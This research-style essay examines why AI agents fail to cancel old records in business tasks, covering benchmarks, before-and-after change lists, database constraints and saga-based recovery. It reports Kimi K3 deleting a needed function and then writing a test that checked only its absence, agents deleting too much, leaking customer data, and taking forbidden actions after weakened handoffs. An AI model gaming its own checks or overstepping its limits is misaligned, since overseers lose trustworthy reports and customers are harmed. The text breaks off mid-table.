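No published work appears to measure directly whether agents avoid deletions in business tasks because deletions are risky. The idea is plausible, since agents should hold back from some deletions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, includes a request that would wipe the user's working directory. The right response is to carry out the safe parts of the request and refuse the deletion. An agent that applied this rule too broadly would open plan B without cancelling plan A. But wiping a directory is far more drastic than cancelling a subscription, and the example doesn't show that agents confuse the two. Toloka's finding that agents err toward inaction doesn't establish caution about deletion either, since it also covers steps that add something.

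Coding agents are willing to delete. Of the 1,201 failed runs in RepoClean, only 2.1% deleted nothing. All seven models also broke software that had been working. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the project still needed, then wrote and passed a test that checked only that the function was gone. In the deletion-only tasks, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from deleting too much.

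This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a coding agent can usually restore a deleted line, while a cancelled subscription may be impossible to restore, particularly if the company no longer sells that plan at the old price. A cautious agent should treat the two cases differently, but none of these tests varied how easily the agent could undo a deletion. If agents left plan A active equally often whether or not staff could restore it, caution would be a poor explanation for this behavior.

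### Testing the explanations separately

Only the explanation that agents fail to check the existing records first has support from office tasks, and *ClawForge* inferred that cause from duplicates, not from skipped removals. A controlled experiment supports the wording explanation, but only for code. Researchers have measured the preference for adding in puzzles, text and code, and applying it to business records is an inference. The tools explanation rests on an analogy with finding lines of code, and the caution explanation is so far a guess. If a company had to try one remedy today, naming the removal in every request would be the best bet, since it takes almost no effort.

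An experiment on plan changes could separate the causes. It would vary three things:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Move her to plan B" | "Move her to plan B and cancel her old plan" |
| Tool shape | Cancelling requires an identifier from a separate search | Cancelling requires only the customer's name and the plan's name |
| Reversibility | The tool's description says that cancellation is final | The description says that staff can restore the plan for 30 days |

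The longer request says "her old plan" rather than "plan A", so the agent still has to look up which plan that is. If the request named the plan, the change in wording would also help an agent that hadn't looked it up.

The three choices combine into eight versions. Trying each of 75 customers in every version would give 600 runs, and each row of the table would compare 300 runs with the other 300. That is roughly enough to detect a fall in leftover plans from 30% to 20%, assuming the runs are independent. The grading should record the status of plans A and B separately, which existing benchmarks mostly don't report, and note whether the agent ever retrieved plan A's record.

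Two further sets of runs would test the remaining explanations. In one, the request would list the customer's active plans by name only, because including the identifiers would also make the plans easier to cancel. If leftover plans became much rarer, the agents' failure to check for active plans was part of the problem.

The other set would reverse the request. The agent would receive "Take her off plan A", with a note on the customer's account that plan B is the agreed replacement, so the request would mention only the removal. If agents failed to open B about as often as they failed to cancel A in the original version, the wording would explain both failures without assuming that models prefer adding.

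## Listing everything that must change before the agent starts

The request "Move her to plan B" doesn't mention plan A, so the agent needs some other reminder to cancel plan A. One option is to list every record that must change before changing any of them. Writing the list requires looking up the existing records and stating the removal, which addresses two of the likely causes of skipped removals.

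### From a request to a list

The procedure has four steps:

1. Look up everything the customer has now.
2. Decide which of those things the new plan replaces.
3. Find whatever depends on the things it replaces.
4. Write one line for each record, with its value before the change, its value after, and the policy that requires it.

The lookup has to return every match, because otherwise the agent may see only one of a customer's two subscriptions. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which the lookup hid a second matching record, and many agents changed whichever record they could see. In one retail test, two customers matched the same search. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked their data. Both errors became less common when the lookup showed every match, but even a partly masked list revealed the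 other customer's street name. An agent should therefore establish which customer it is dealing with before it lists everything that customer has.

The second step, cancelling the old plan, depends on company policy, which may be scattered across the agent's instructions and tool definitions or not written down at all. *AgenTest* (2026), a method for testing whether agents follow business rules, starts from this problem and rewrites the rules in "Given-When-Then" form. For the plan change, the rule might read, "Given a customer with an active plan, when the customer moves to another plan, then the old plan ends the same day." If the company lets customers hold two plans at once, no policy requires the cancellation, and the agent should ask the customer whether to cancel the old plan.

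For the third step, the agent can search for every record that contains plan A's identifier. This search should find the seats and any scheduled charges in the same system. It will miss records that mention the plan only by name and anything in a product the agent doesn't search.

Here is the list for the plan change on 1 March. It adds a few records to the earlier example, including a pending request for five more seats on A.

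| Record | Before | After | Policy that requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | Does not exist | Active, $300 a month | The customer's request |
| Plan A | Active, $400 a month | Cancelled | A customer has one plan at a time |
| Seats on B | 0 | 20 | A switch keeps the number of seats |
| Seats on A | 20 | 0 | A cancelled plan has no seats |
| Charge for A on 15 March | Scheduled, $400 | Removed | No charges after cancellation |
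| Request for five more seats on A | Awaiting approval | Withdrawn | Approvals end with the plan they concern |
| Credit | $0 | $200 | The company credits unused prepaid days |
| February invoice for A | Paid, $400 | Unchanged | Finance keeps all issued invoices |
| Contact details | Current | Unchanged | Nobody asked to change them |

The scheduled charge and the pending approval are easy to miss. If a separate program runs the monthly charges, the customer could still pay $400 on 15 March for a plan that the records show as cancelled. If a manager approves the seat request a week later, the system might add five seats to a plan that no longer exists. An agent could also remove too much. If it removed everything connected with A, it would delete the invoice, which the company has to keep.

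The job transfer needs the same kind of list, with one line for each permission the employee holds. The policy column matters even more there, because some access from the old job may have to stay.

### Effects that the agent cannot see

A list made this way can still be incomplete, because business software often changes records automatically. A company might have a rule that reactivates any plan with seats assigned to it. If an agent cancelled plan A before clearing its seats, the agent would get a success message, and then the rule would reactivate the plan.

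In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a system full of such rules, a developer copy of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. Companies use ServiceNow to manage equipment, user accounts and IT incidents. In one example, a user who holds more than three assets loses a level of security clearance. A second workflow then takes away any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user now has. The agent that assigned the extra asset sees only that the assignment succeeded.

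In 184 of the benchmark's 234 tasks, the model only predicts or analyses changes. In the other 50, an agent has to carry out a job, which takes 13 actions on average, without breaking a stated constraint such as a limit of three active incidents per user. In these 50 tasks, the researchers showed the agent its tools' ordinary responses, either alone or with an audit log that gave the old and new value of each changed field, including changes made by hidden workflows.

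| Model | Completed, without logs | Completed, with logs | Completed with no constraint broken, without logs | Completed with no constraint broken, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

With 50 tasks, 2% is a single task, so the differences between models are uncertain. But all four models did better with the logs on both measures. Even with them, the best result was 15 clean completions out of 50. Gupta and colleagues found that agents couldn't keep track of so many changes. One sample log, from a single update, lists 88 changed fields in four tables.

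They also found that workflows sometimes reversed work the agent had done, while the agent still treated the task as complete. They describe this as a common error but don't say how many runs it affected. The failure rates are probably higher than a typical company would see, because the researchers designed the tasks to set off hidden workflows and the agents had to follow a prescribed order of steps.

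Newer models do better, but they still fail most of the time without help. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, on 20 of the same 50 tasks in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. Plain agents completed 20% to 35% of the tasks without breaking a constraint. The researchers then built a system that infers possible hidden rules from earlier runs, tests them by experiment, records those that pass, and checks each action against company policy. With this system, the same models completed 65% to 80%. For one model, deleting the recorded rules cut the score from 75% to 40%, a bigger drop than removing any other part they tested.

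The 20 test tasks were new versions of task types the system had already practised on, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar work. But a billing department mostly repeats the same few operations. It could make one plan change in a test copy of its system, compare all the records before and after, and add any changes missing from its list.

Such a list can go out of date, and agents seem particularly bad at noticing when a rule has been removed. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had agents work out 25 hidden rules in a ServiceNow environment by experiment. The researchers then changed one rule, then added one, and then removed one. All three models learned the changed rule and the new one, but none deleted the removed rule from its notes.

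The models had the evidence they needed to notice that the rule was gone. Each one edited a field that used to trigger the rule, saw that nothing happened, and read a list of active rules that no longer included the rule. Mishra and colleagues point out that a changed or added rule produces an unexpected value, which the agent then has to explain. A removed rule produces only an empty field, and the agent's procedure did not require it to compare that field with its prediction.

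An agent that relies on an outdated rule could easily leave a change half-finished. Suppose the billing system used to cancel the old plan automatically whenever a new one opened, but an administrator has switched that rule off. An agent that still relies on the rule will open plan B and leave plan A active. The line for plan A should therefore stay on the list even when a rule is supposed to cancel the plan, so that somebody confirms the cancellation. An audit log may not be enough to confirm it. In the system that Mishra and colleagues used, the log had no entry for a newly created record.

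### How a listed removal gets lost

An agent can have an accurate list and still not follow it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured how much an agent's performance depends on the way it receives the list. The agents ran simulated purchasing projects, with steps such as selecting a vendor and placing an order. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for the steps out of order, cancelled one partway through and mentioned some that were already finished. A run succeeded only if the agent did every required step exactly once, unless told to repeat it, and did no blocked or cancelled steps.

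The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, the agent had only the conversation so far. In the second, it also saw an accurate checklist on every turn. In the third, it got a direct instruction on each turn, such as "step 10 is already done, do not redo it". In the fourth, software also refused any action that conflicted with the record. The results are for one model, Qwen3-235B, on ten-step projects, with 128 runs for each figure.

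| What the agent got | Success without step-by-step reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction on each turn | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction, and software that refuses wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

Showing the agent a correct list was much less effective than telling it what the list meant for the current step. With reasoning on, the checklist made no difference at this project size, though it raised success from 63% to 88% on denser 15-step projects. Agents without reasoning did better when they kept their own list (70%) than when they saw the accurate one (55%), even though nobody checked what they wrote. This modestly supports having the agent write the before-and-after table itself.

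These results are weaker evidence about skipped removals than the percentages imply, because most of the errors were repeats of finished work. In an earlier version of the test, which didn't tell agents to do each step only once, agents with only the conversation repeated a finished step 43% of the times the user mentioned one. They left out only 2% of the steps they should have done. The user in this test also asked for every step by name, whereas nobody asks a billing agent to cancel plan A. Software that refuses wrong actions can't make an agent take a missing one. For a removal, the useful part is probably the direct instruction, such as "Plan A is still active. Cancel it now."

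The software also has to match each request to the right line. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the user's requests, success with refusals fell from 100% to 78% on a set of 64 projects, mostly because the software matched a request to the wrong step. It then reported to the agent that a step was done or blocked when it was still outstanding.

A requirement can also weaken when one agent passes work to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,296 simulated office tasks with six model configurations. In each task, a first agent correctly identified a requirement that had to be met before the work could go ahead, such as a security review before sharing a document. A second step produced a handoff note. Another agent then read the note, but not the full policy, and chose an action.

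When the note carried the requirement over directly, the requirement always survived and the last agent never took a forbidden action. When the note left the missing approval for someone to sort out later, the requirement weakened or disappeared in 76.7% of cases, and the last agent took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising damaged 97.2% of the notes but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of cases. Notes often kept the requirement but changed how binding it was. In one example, the note still included the missing approval, but as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline.

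This outcome was partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers chose forms of handoff they expected to weaken requirements, and they told the last agent to treat an explicit block as binding and a mere caution as optional. Models also differed widely, with GPT-5.4-mini taking no forbidden actions in 216 tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning taking them in 58.3%. The requirements were all prohibitions, so applying the results to a removal is an inference, but a plausible one, since "cancel plan A before closing the request" could easily become "plan A may need attention".

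In the same study, 81.2% of damaged notes led to a forbidden action. Adding only an explicit statement that the work must stop reduced this to zero, while adding only the missing condition left it at 73.4%. So a line such as "Plan A is still active" is probably too weak. "Do not close this request until plan A is cancelled" is better, and the line should also name who is responsible and what to do if the cancellation fails. The safest handoff is to copy the table unchanged, because a summary gives the next agent only someone's interpretation of it.

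### Who should write the list

A person could write the list once for each type of operation. A billing manager would write the list for a plan change, and the agent would fill in the customer's identifiers and amounts. The list would then always include cancelling the old plan, even if the request didn't mention it. But a standard list won't fit a customer who has three active plans or shares seats with a subsidiary. Somebody also has to update it when the system's automatic rules change.

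Having the model write a list for each request covers more of these cases. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) partly uses this approach to find failures in agents' traces. A model reads the request, the agent's instructions and the tool descriptions, then derives the expected steps and final state.

Models can be good at listing what must change when the requirements are written down. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, had a model extract 509 requirements from the instructions for 87 tasks. The model hadn't seen the tasks' official tests, yet 573 of the 585 tests matched a requirement, about 30% of them only approximately. Seven models then carried out the tasks and met 79.6% to 86.4% of the requirements, so in that study meeting the requirements was a bigger problem than listing them.

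Cancelling plan A is harder because the request only implies it. Li and colleagues' system could block completion only over requirements that it could trace to the instructions and reliably check, and it treated unclear ones as advice. It might well treat an implied cancellation as advice too, which is how requirements stopped being binding in the handoff study. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness in how models translate requirements into formal logic. The leading models produce valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often fail to capture what the person meant.

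Models also make mistakes about what else must change when something is removed. In the purchasing projects, the models always recorded which step the user had cancelled, but they correctly updated the steps that depended on it in only 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the project. Sometimes the cancelled step stayed in the record as a condition for later work, so the software blocked steps that should have gone ahead. The seats and the scheduled charge depend on plan A in the same way.

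The most serious risk is that one mistake spoils both the work and the check. If the model fails to identify A as something to cancel, it will leave A off the list and not cancel it, and any test based on that list will still pass.

Human approval is supposed to catch this, but a person who reads only the list can easily miss a line that isn't there. The approver should see the list next to everything the first lookup returned. An ordinary program can help by rejecting any list that leaves out a record the lookup found, so that even records that won't change need a line marked "unchanged". The model could still wrongly mark plan A as unchanged, but a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing that mistake because it appears on the list. Neither the program nor the reviewer can catch a record that the lookup never found.

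No published experiment appears to compare these arrangements on business records. For common operations, it is probably best to have a person write a standard list and let the model add lines but not delete them. A person would then approve only the lists where the model added a line or proposed another departure from the standard list. If that happened in 5 of every 100 plan changes, the company would review five lists instead of 100, and all 100 lists would still include the line for cancelling plan A.

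## Choosing the order of steps and preparing to undo them

The best way to switch a customer from plan A to plan B is a single operation that opens B and cancels A together, because the agent then can't stop between the two. If no such operation exists, the order of the steps determines what the customer is left with if the agent stops early.

### One operation for both halves

If one database holds both plans, a programmer can put the two changes in a transaction. The program starts the transaction, writes the new record for B, marks A as cancelled and then commits, which makes both changes permanent at the same moment. If the program crashes before committing, the database discards both.

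A transaction protects only the changes it contains. If an agent writes its own database commands and creates a customer's new subscription but doesn't cancel the old one, the database commits the change without an error. It is safer for a programmer to write the transaction once and give the agent a tool that runs it. For example, the agent could have one "change plan" tool that takes a customer and a new plan, instead of separate tools for creating and cancelling subscriptions.

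Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* similarly suggests that one tool handle steps that agents often chain together. For example, a scheduling tool could find a free time and create the event. The article warns that agents may mistakenly call too few tools and that overlapping tools can distract them. If the old "create subscription" tool stays available, the agent can still use it to open B and leave A unchanged, so the company should restrict that tool to customers with no active plan.

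An article from the Agentic AI Foundation also argues for moving multi-step work inside tools. It cites benchmarks in which agents failed more than half the time on jobs with six or more tool calls in a row. If errors were independent, a 50% failure rate over six calls would mean agents got about 89% of individual calls right. At that rate, a plan change would fail about 21% of the time if it took two calls and 11% if it took one. Errors within a run are rarely independent, so these figures are a rough guide.

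Some vendors already combine the two halves. Shopify's *App Subscription Replacement Behavior* describes how a merchant's new subscription to an add-on app replaces the existing one, either immediately or at the start of the next billing cycle. If the change waits for the next cycle, the old subscription correctly stays active until then. In the forum thread *Active Subscription Not Updated*, a developer found that the field for a pending update was empty during this wait. An agent that looked at the same records might conclude that the change had failed and try again.

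Even a single request may not meet every condition on the list. When a plan change requires an immediate payment and the payment fails, Stripe still changes the plan and marks the subscription as past due. Stripe's pending updates option delays the change until the customer has paid.

### A rule against two active plans

A company can also set up its database to reject a second active plan. PostgreSQL's *Partial Indexes*, part of the manual for a widely used database, shows how to write such a rule for a table of test results. The table can hold any number of unsuccessful results for a given subject and target, but only one successful result. The same technique works for subscriptions:

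```
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_active_plan
ON subscriptions (customer_id)
WHERE status = 'active';
```

A customer can now have any number of cancelled plans but only one active plan. If the agent forgets about A and tries to open B while A is still active, the database returns an error that the agent can react to.

The rule allows a customer to have no active plan, so it won't catch an agent that cancels A and never opens B. It also forces the agent to cancel A first, even inside a transaction, because PostgreSQL checks the index each time it writes a row. The agent may also react badly to the error. It could get around the rule by creating a second customer record and opening B there, much as another agent created incident INC_101 after a failed search.

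The company could give supplier approval and invoice payment the same label and allow each employee only one active permission with that label. The database would then reject the approval permission for an employee who held the payment permission until someone had revoked it. Employees need many permissions at once, so the limit would apply only to permissions that share the label.

When a vendor holds the records, the customer company usually can't add such a rule itself. Stripe's *Limit customers to one subscription* describes a feature that directs customers who already have a subscription to manage it instead of starting another. The feature is part of Stripe's checkout, where customers sign up for themselves, so a company shouldn't rely on it to stop an agent from creating a duplicate subscription by another route.

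### Why separate systems rarely share a transaction

Suppose the subscription, the seats and the credit are in products from three vendors. The standard way to make one transaction cover all three is two-phase commit. A coordinating program has each system prepare its change and report whether it can commit. If all three can, the program has them commit; otherwise, it has them all discard the change.

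A system that has voted yes must keep its records locked until it receives the coordinator's decision, which could take a very long time if the coordinator crashes. A vendor has little reason to let a customer's software lock its records like this.

Database researchers described the problem long before companies rented most of their software. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues wrote in 1990 that transactions across several databases are hard mainly because each database has to remain autonomous. Even programmers who control all the systems often avoid such transactions. Pat Helland once strongly advocated platforms that provide them, but he argues in *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* that developers of large, scalable applications generally don't rely on them.

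*Your Coffee Shop Doesn't Use Two-Phase Commit* (Hohpe, 2005) describes three ways Starbucks handles orders that go wrong. If a customer can't pay for a drink that has already been made, the staff throw it away. If they make the wrong drink, they make another, and if the machine breaks, they refund the money. A billing department has the same three choices when a plan change fails partway. It can accept the loss, retry the failed step or undo the steps that worked.

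### How a saga works

Sagas turn retrying and undoing into a procedure. Long transactions hold on to a database's resources and delay shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, T1 to Tn. Each commits as soon as it finishes, so other work can run in between.

A database can't roll back a step that has already committed. Every step except the last therefore has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn−1, which reverses its business effect. The last step doesn't need one, because the saga is complete once it commits. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

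- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, where j is less than n

In the first sequence, every step succeeds. In the second, the saga stops after step j and undoes the completed steps in reverse order, since later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, the program should remove the seats on B before it cancels B. In the formal definition of sagas in *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* (2010), compensations for steps that ran in parallel also run in parallel.

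Undoing the completed steps is called backward recovery. The alternative, forward recovery, is to retry the failed step and carry on. *Saga patterns*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, calls these compensation and continuation.

### The plan change with a failure at step three

The plan change can be written as a saga of four steps. For brevity, step three also removes everything attached to plan A, including its seats and the charge scheduled for 15 March.

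| Step | What it does | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Opens plan B and creates a $300 bill | C1: cancel B and the bill |
| T2 | Assigns 20 seats on B | C2: remove those seats |
| T3 | Cancels plan A | C3: reopen A on the old terms, if the company still can |
| T4 | Posts the $200 credit | None needed, because this is the last step |

Suppose the first two steps succeed but the billing system rejects the third. Both plans are then active, and the customer is due to pay $700 a month.

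With backward recovery, the program runs C2 and then C1. The customer is back on plan A, with 20 seats, paying $400 a month. This isn't what the customer asked for, but the records are valid again. With forward recovery, the program retries T3 until it succeeds and then posts the credit.

Whether to retry or undo depends on why the step failed. If the billing system is down for ten minutes, retrying makes sense. If plan A has a minimum term that runs until December, retrying won't help, so the program should undo the first two steps and report the reason.

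A missing response is more dangerous than a rejection, because the billing system may have cancelled A anyway. If the program then runs C2 and C1, it cancels B as well, and 20 people lose the product. The program therefore has to check whether A is still active before it decides whether to continue or undo the earlier steps. If it retries, an idempotency key, which identifies a repeated request, prevents the request from taking effect twice.

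A compensation can fail too. *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* treats this as a catastrophic event that ends the whole process. If C2 succeeded and C1 failed, the customer would have two active plans, one of them with no seats, and a person would have to sort it out.

### The point of no return

Some steps are hard or impossible to undo, so programmers need to know which ones they are before choosing an order. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* divides steps into three types:

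- **Compensable steps** come first, and the program can undo them.
- **The pivot step** is the point of no return. Once it succeeds, the saga can only go forward.
- **Retryable steps** come after the pivot. The program can repeat them safely until they succeed.

The idea goes back at least to *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992), which allowed each part of a transaction to be either compensatable or retriable.

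In the plan change, opening B and assigning its seats are compensable. Cancelling A is the pivot if the company no longer sells that plan at the old price. Posting the credit is retryable because it should succeed once the system is working.

A saga can safely include only one step that the company can't undo and that might also fail permanently. Suppose an agent is replacing service A with service B. Cancelling A is final, and B requires a non-refundable annual contract that the new vendor might decline. If the agent cancels A first, the new vendor may decline the contract and leave the customer with neither service. If it signs the contract first, the cancellation may fail and leave the customer paying for both. Neither order is safe, so a person should confirm both steps with the vendors before the agent starts.

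A company can usually cancel a new subscription more easily than it can restore an old one, so a well-designed saga tends to put the additive steps first and the removal later. This order makes failures easiest to undo, but an agent that stops too early will skip the removal and likely leave the old subscription active.

### What compensation can't restore

A compensating transaction is a new change, and Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that simply restoring the old state may not be possible. If the customer updates a phone number while the saga is running, restoring an earlier copy of the records would erase the new number and break a keep condition. C1 and C2 should therefore reverse only what T1 and T2 did.

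Restoring the records doesn't undo every effect of a failed saga. Staff can't unsend an email that welcomes the customer to plan B, though they can send a correction. The customer may also have spent a credit that the company needs to take back. If the agent posts the $200 credit early and the customer spends $150 of it on extra storage before the cancellation of A fails, taking back the full $200 would leave the account $150 in debt. The company would then have to bill the customer or write off the money. The agent can avoid both problems by posting the credit and sending the email after the pivot.

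A transaction in a single database normally hides unfinished work, but other people and programs can see each step of a saga as soon as it commits. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a software-architecture reference, notes that compensation doesn't remove audit records or the intermediate states that others have already seen.

Between T1 and T3, the customer has two active plans. The monthly billing program could charge for both if it runs then, and a sales report could count the customer twice. Microsoft calls this a dirty read, meaning that one process reads data that another has not finished changing. It also describes lost updates, in which one process overwrites another's change. For example, if a manager adds five seats to plan A after the agent has counted 20, the customer could end up with 20 seats on B instead of 25.

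One remedy is what Microsoft calls a semantic lock. The agent's software marks the customer's account "plan change in progress" before T1, and the billing program skips any account with that mark. This works only if every other program respects the lock, and a company can't easily make a vendor's billing program do so. Another remedy is to reread the number of seats just before cancelling A and start again if it has changed.

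### Adding first or removing first

When the two halves have to be separate steps, the company should choose their order based on what happens if the agent misses the second one. Suppose the agent misses it in 5% of plan changes. A double charge costs $400, and a gap in service costs $2,000, because 20 people each lose $100 worth of work.

| Order | If the agent misses the second step | Cost when it happens | Average cost per plan change |
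|---|---|---|---|
| Open B, then cancel A | The customer pays for both plans | $400 | 5% × $400 = $20 |
| Cancel A, then open B | The customer has no plan | $2,000 | 5% × $2,000 = $100 |

Adding first is therefore much cheaper in this example. A double charge is also easier to fix, since the company can refund the money but can't give the customer back a lost day of work.

The calculation assumes somebody notices the double charge within a month. After five months, the customer has overpaid by $2,000, and the advantage is gone. People would report a missing product much sooner, probably on the first morning.

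It also assumes that agents miss removals and additions equally often. If they miss removals more often, putting the removal second costs more than the table shows, but adding first remains cheaper unless agents miss removals more than five times as often as additions. In the benchmark on building files, Claude Opus 4.6 lost about four times as many points on deletions as on creations, so a gap of more than five times is possible, though building files are very different from billing.

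A third option is to create B as an inactive plan, then end A and start B in a single request. If the agent misses the second step, the customer stays on A and pays $400 instead of $300. The average cost falls to $5 per plan change (5% of $100) for each month that nobody notices. This works only if the vendor's system supports inactive plans and can make the switch in one request.

For the employee who moves from paying invoices to approving suppliers, it is better to reverse the order and remove the old permission before adding the new one. If the agent adds the new permission first and then misses the removal, the employee has both and could commit the fake-supplier fraud. If the agent removes the old permission first and never adds the new one, the employee can't do the new job and will probably ask for access the same day.

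Suppose a day without the approval permission costs $200 in delayed work, and one in every 200 leftover payment permissions leads to a $100,000 fraud. A leftover permission then costs $500 on average. If the agent misses the second step 5% of the time, removing first costs an average of $10 per transfer and adding first costs $25. The fraud figures are guesses, and the better order also depends on the job. A gap in a hospital pharmacist's access could harm patients, so in that case it might be better to add first and have a person check the removal.

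### Removals that the agent never attempts

Sagas have a serious limitation for this kind of failure because compensation starts only when something reports a problem. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery system for AI agents that records every tool call and undoes completed calls when a job fails. The paper describes the system's compensation logic as "triggered by tool-level failure signals, timeouts, or other failure events".

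If an agent never tries to cancel A, the log contains only completed calls, so the recovery software finds no failed cancellation to retry and no failure that would trigger an undo. A saga's guarantee covers only the steps in the saga. If the agent chooses the steps as it goes and never includes T3, it completes every step of a three-step saga, but the customer still pays for both plans.

Perera and colleagues also let users write prompts that scan for errors the tools don't report. A company could use one to check whether the customer still has an old plan. But somebody has to think of that check in advance, and a model has to do it correctly.

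A fixed workflow gives more protection because it keeps the list of steps outside the model. Microsoft describes two ways of running a saga. In choreography, each service sends a message when it finishes, which starts the next step. In orchestration, a central coordinator sends each service instructions and stores the state of every task. Orchestration suits this problem better because one program holds the whole list of steps.

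The agent would call the "change plan" tool with the customer's identifier and the new plan, and the coordinator would run T1 to T4. If the model wrote "All done" after T2, the coordinator would still go on to cancel A. If the cancellation failed, the coordinator would have a record of the unfinished step and could retry it or undo the earlier steps.

The agent can still choose the wrong workflow. If it picks "new subscription" instead of "change plan", the coordinator completes every step correctly and leaves the customer with two plans. The saga would not catch this mistake, but a rule that allows only one active plan would. The workflow's author can also forget a step, which would leave the same gap in every plan change, but this error is easier to find and needs fixing only once.

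But a fixed workflow is less flexible. Perera and colleagues point out that many agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so a developer who wrote the recovery steps by hand would have to anticipate every possible path. The number of paths grows quickly, since customers who may or may not have an annual contract, a discount, shared seats and a second plan already give 16 combinations. A customer might also ask, halfway through the switch, to keep five seats on plan A until the end of the month. An agent that chooses its own steps could probably arrange this, but a fixed workflow can't unless somebody has written that option into it.

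A company can use different methods for different customers. If 90 of every 100 plan changes follow the standard pattern, the coordinator can handle those, and the other ten can go to staff or to an agent that chooses its own steps. Those ten would still need a separate check on plan A, especially because an old plan is easiest to miss on an unusual account.

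## Transaction systems built for agents

No fixed workflow covers every customer, so some agents will keep choosing their own steps. Since March 2025, researchers have published at least five systems that try to give those agents some of the protection of a transaction or a saga. Most deal with failed calls. A harder case is an agent that opens plan B but never cancels plan A, while every call it makes returns a success response.

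### Undoing completed steps after an error

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to groups of language-model agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. A language model drafts itineraries and the traveller picks one. The software then turns that itinerary into a saga of five bookings (two flights, two hotels and a train), each paired with a cancellation.

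Models tend to lose track of details in long conversations, so SagaLLM keeps three sets of records outside the model:

- the data that the job is about, such as hotel dates, with snapshots
- each step's inputs, outputs and status, the model's reasons for it, and the action that would undo it
- which steps depend on which others, and under what conditions

If the Cologne hotel is full, the software uses the third set to work out which completed bookings to cancel and in what order. The model then replans only the affected part of the trip. Separate validation agents check the work along the way. Each sees only a small amount of text, so that it doesn't lose track too. If one rejects a result, the software can start cancelling bookings as it would after a failed call.

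In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM against four models working alone, using four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, a planning benchmark they also wrote. In one problem, a father's flight to a family Thanksgiving dinner lands three hours late. Claude 3.7's new schedule left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moved the 6:00 dinner to 6:30. In another, set before a wedding, an accident at 1:00 triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 told a driver to set off for the airport at 1:00, although that driver had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original plan.

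SagaLLM's method is to keep what has already happened and apply the delay only to the rest of the journey:

new journey time = time already driven + (delay factor × time remaining)

If travel times triple 10 minutes into a 40-minute trip, the whole trip takes 10 + (3 × 30) = 100 minutes.

The paper states that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but the schedule it prints for OpenAI's o1 also gets everyone to the wedding on time. The paper gives no success rates for any system. All four problems require a schedule, so no vendor had to cancel anything. The tests are decent evidence that models forget constraints when plans change, but they provide little evidence about whether the compensations work.

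### Whether a prompt can find the right cancellation

Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM leaves too much to the language model. The model writes the code that carries out the plan, chooses the call that would undo each step and works out that call's inputs. To undo opening plan B, for example, the model would have to find the cancellation tool and pass it the identifier the billing system issued for B. If the model passed plan A's identifier by mistake, it would cancel plan A instead.

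Their own system, Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), wraps around an existing agent and moves more of the recovery into ordinary code. When a tool call fails, it goes through these steps:

1. If the error looks temporary, the software waits and retries.
2. If retrying fails, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, the software works backwards through its log of tool calls and runs the compensation for every completed one.
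4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

A developer can list the compensating calls in the agent's settings, or a tool's maker can name the compensating tool in the tool's definition. RAC uses a language model to find the call only if neither has done so.

If the model finds nothing either, RAC treats the tool as having no side effects. That is reasonable for a tool that prints text, but it could do serious harm in a plan change. Suppose the agent has opened B and cancelled A, and the credit then fails permanently. If the company has no tool for reopening A, RAC will skip the cancellation when it rolls back and go on to cancel B, leaving the customer with no plan. A saga with a pivot step would avoid this by going forward once A was cancelled.

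Perera and colleagues ran most of their tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fairly old model. They first used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about airlines, retail and telecoms. SagaLLM and RAC scored between 97% and 100% in each area, while a plain LangGraph agent scored between 45% and 90%. But a run could also count as a success if the agent handed the customer over to a person. In telecoms, the only area where the benchmark reports completed jobs separately, RAC completed 99% of jobs and SagaLLM completed 2%.

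On five REALM-Bench problems, nearly every run of every system succeeded. SagaLLM used more tokens than RAC on all five, ranging from less than twice as many to about 26 times as many. The researchers then added three problems with failures that the instructions don't mention, and ran each system three times on each new problem.

| Problem | Plain agent | Plain agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
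|---|---|---|---|---|
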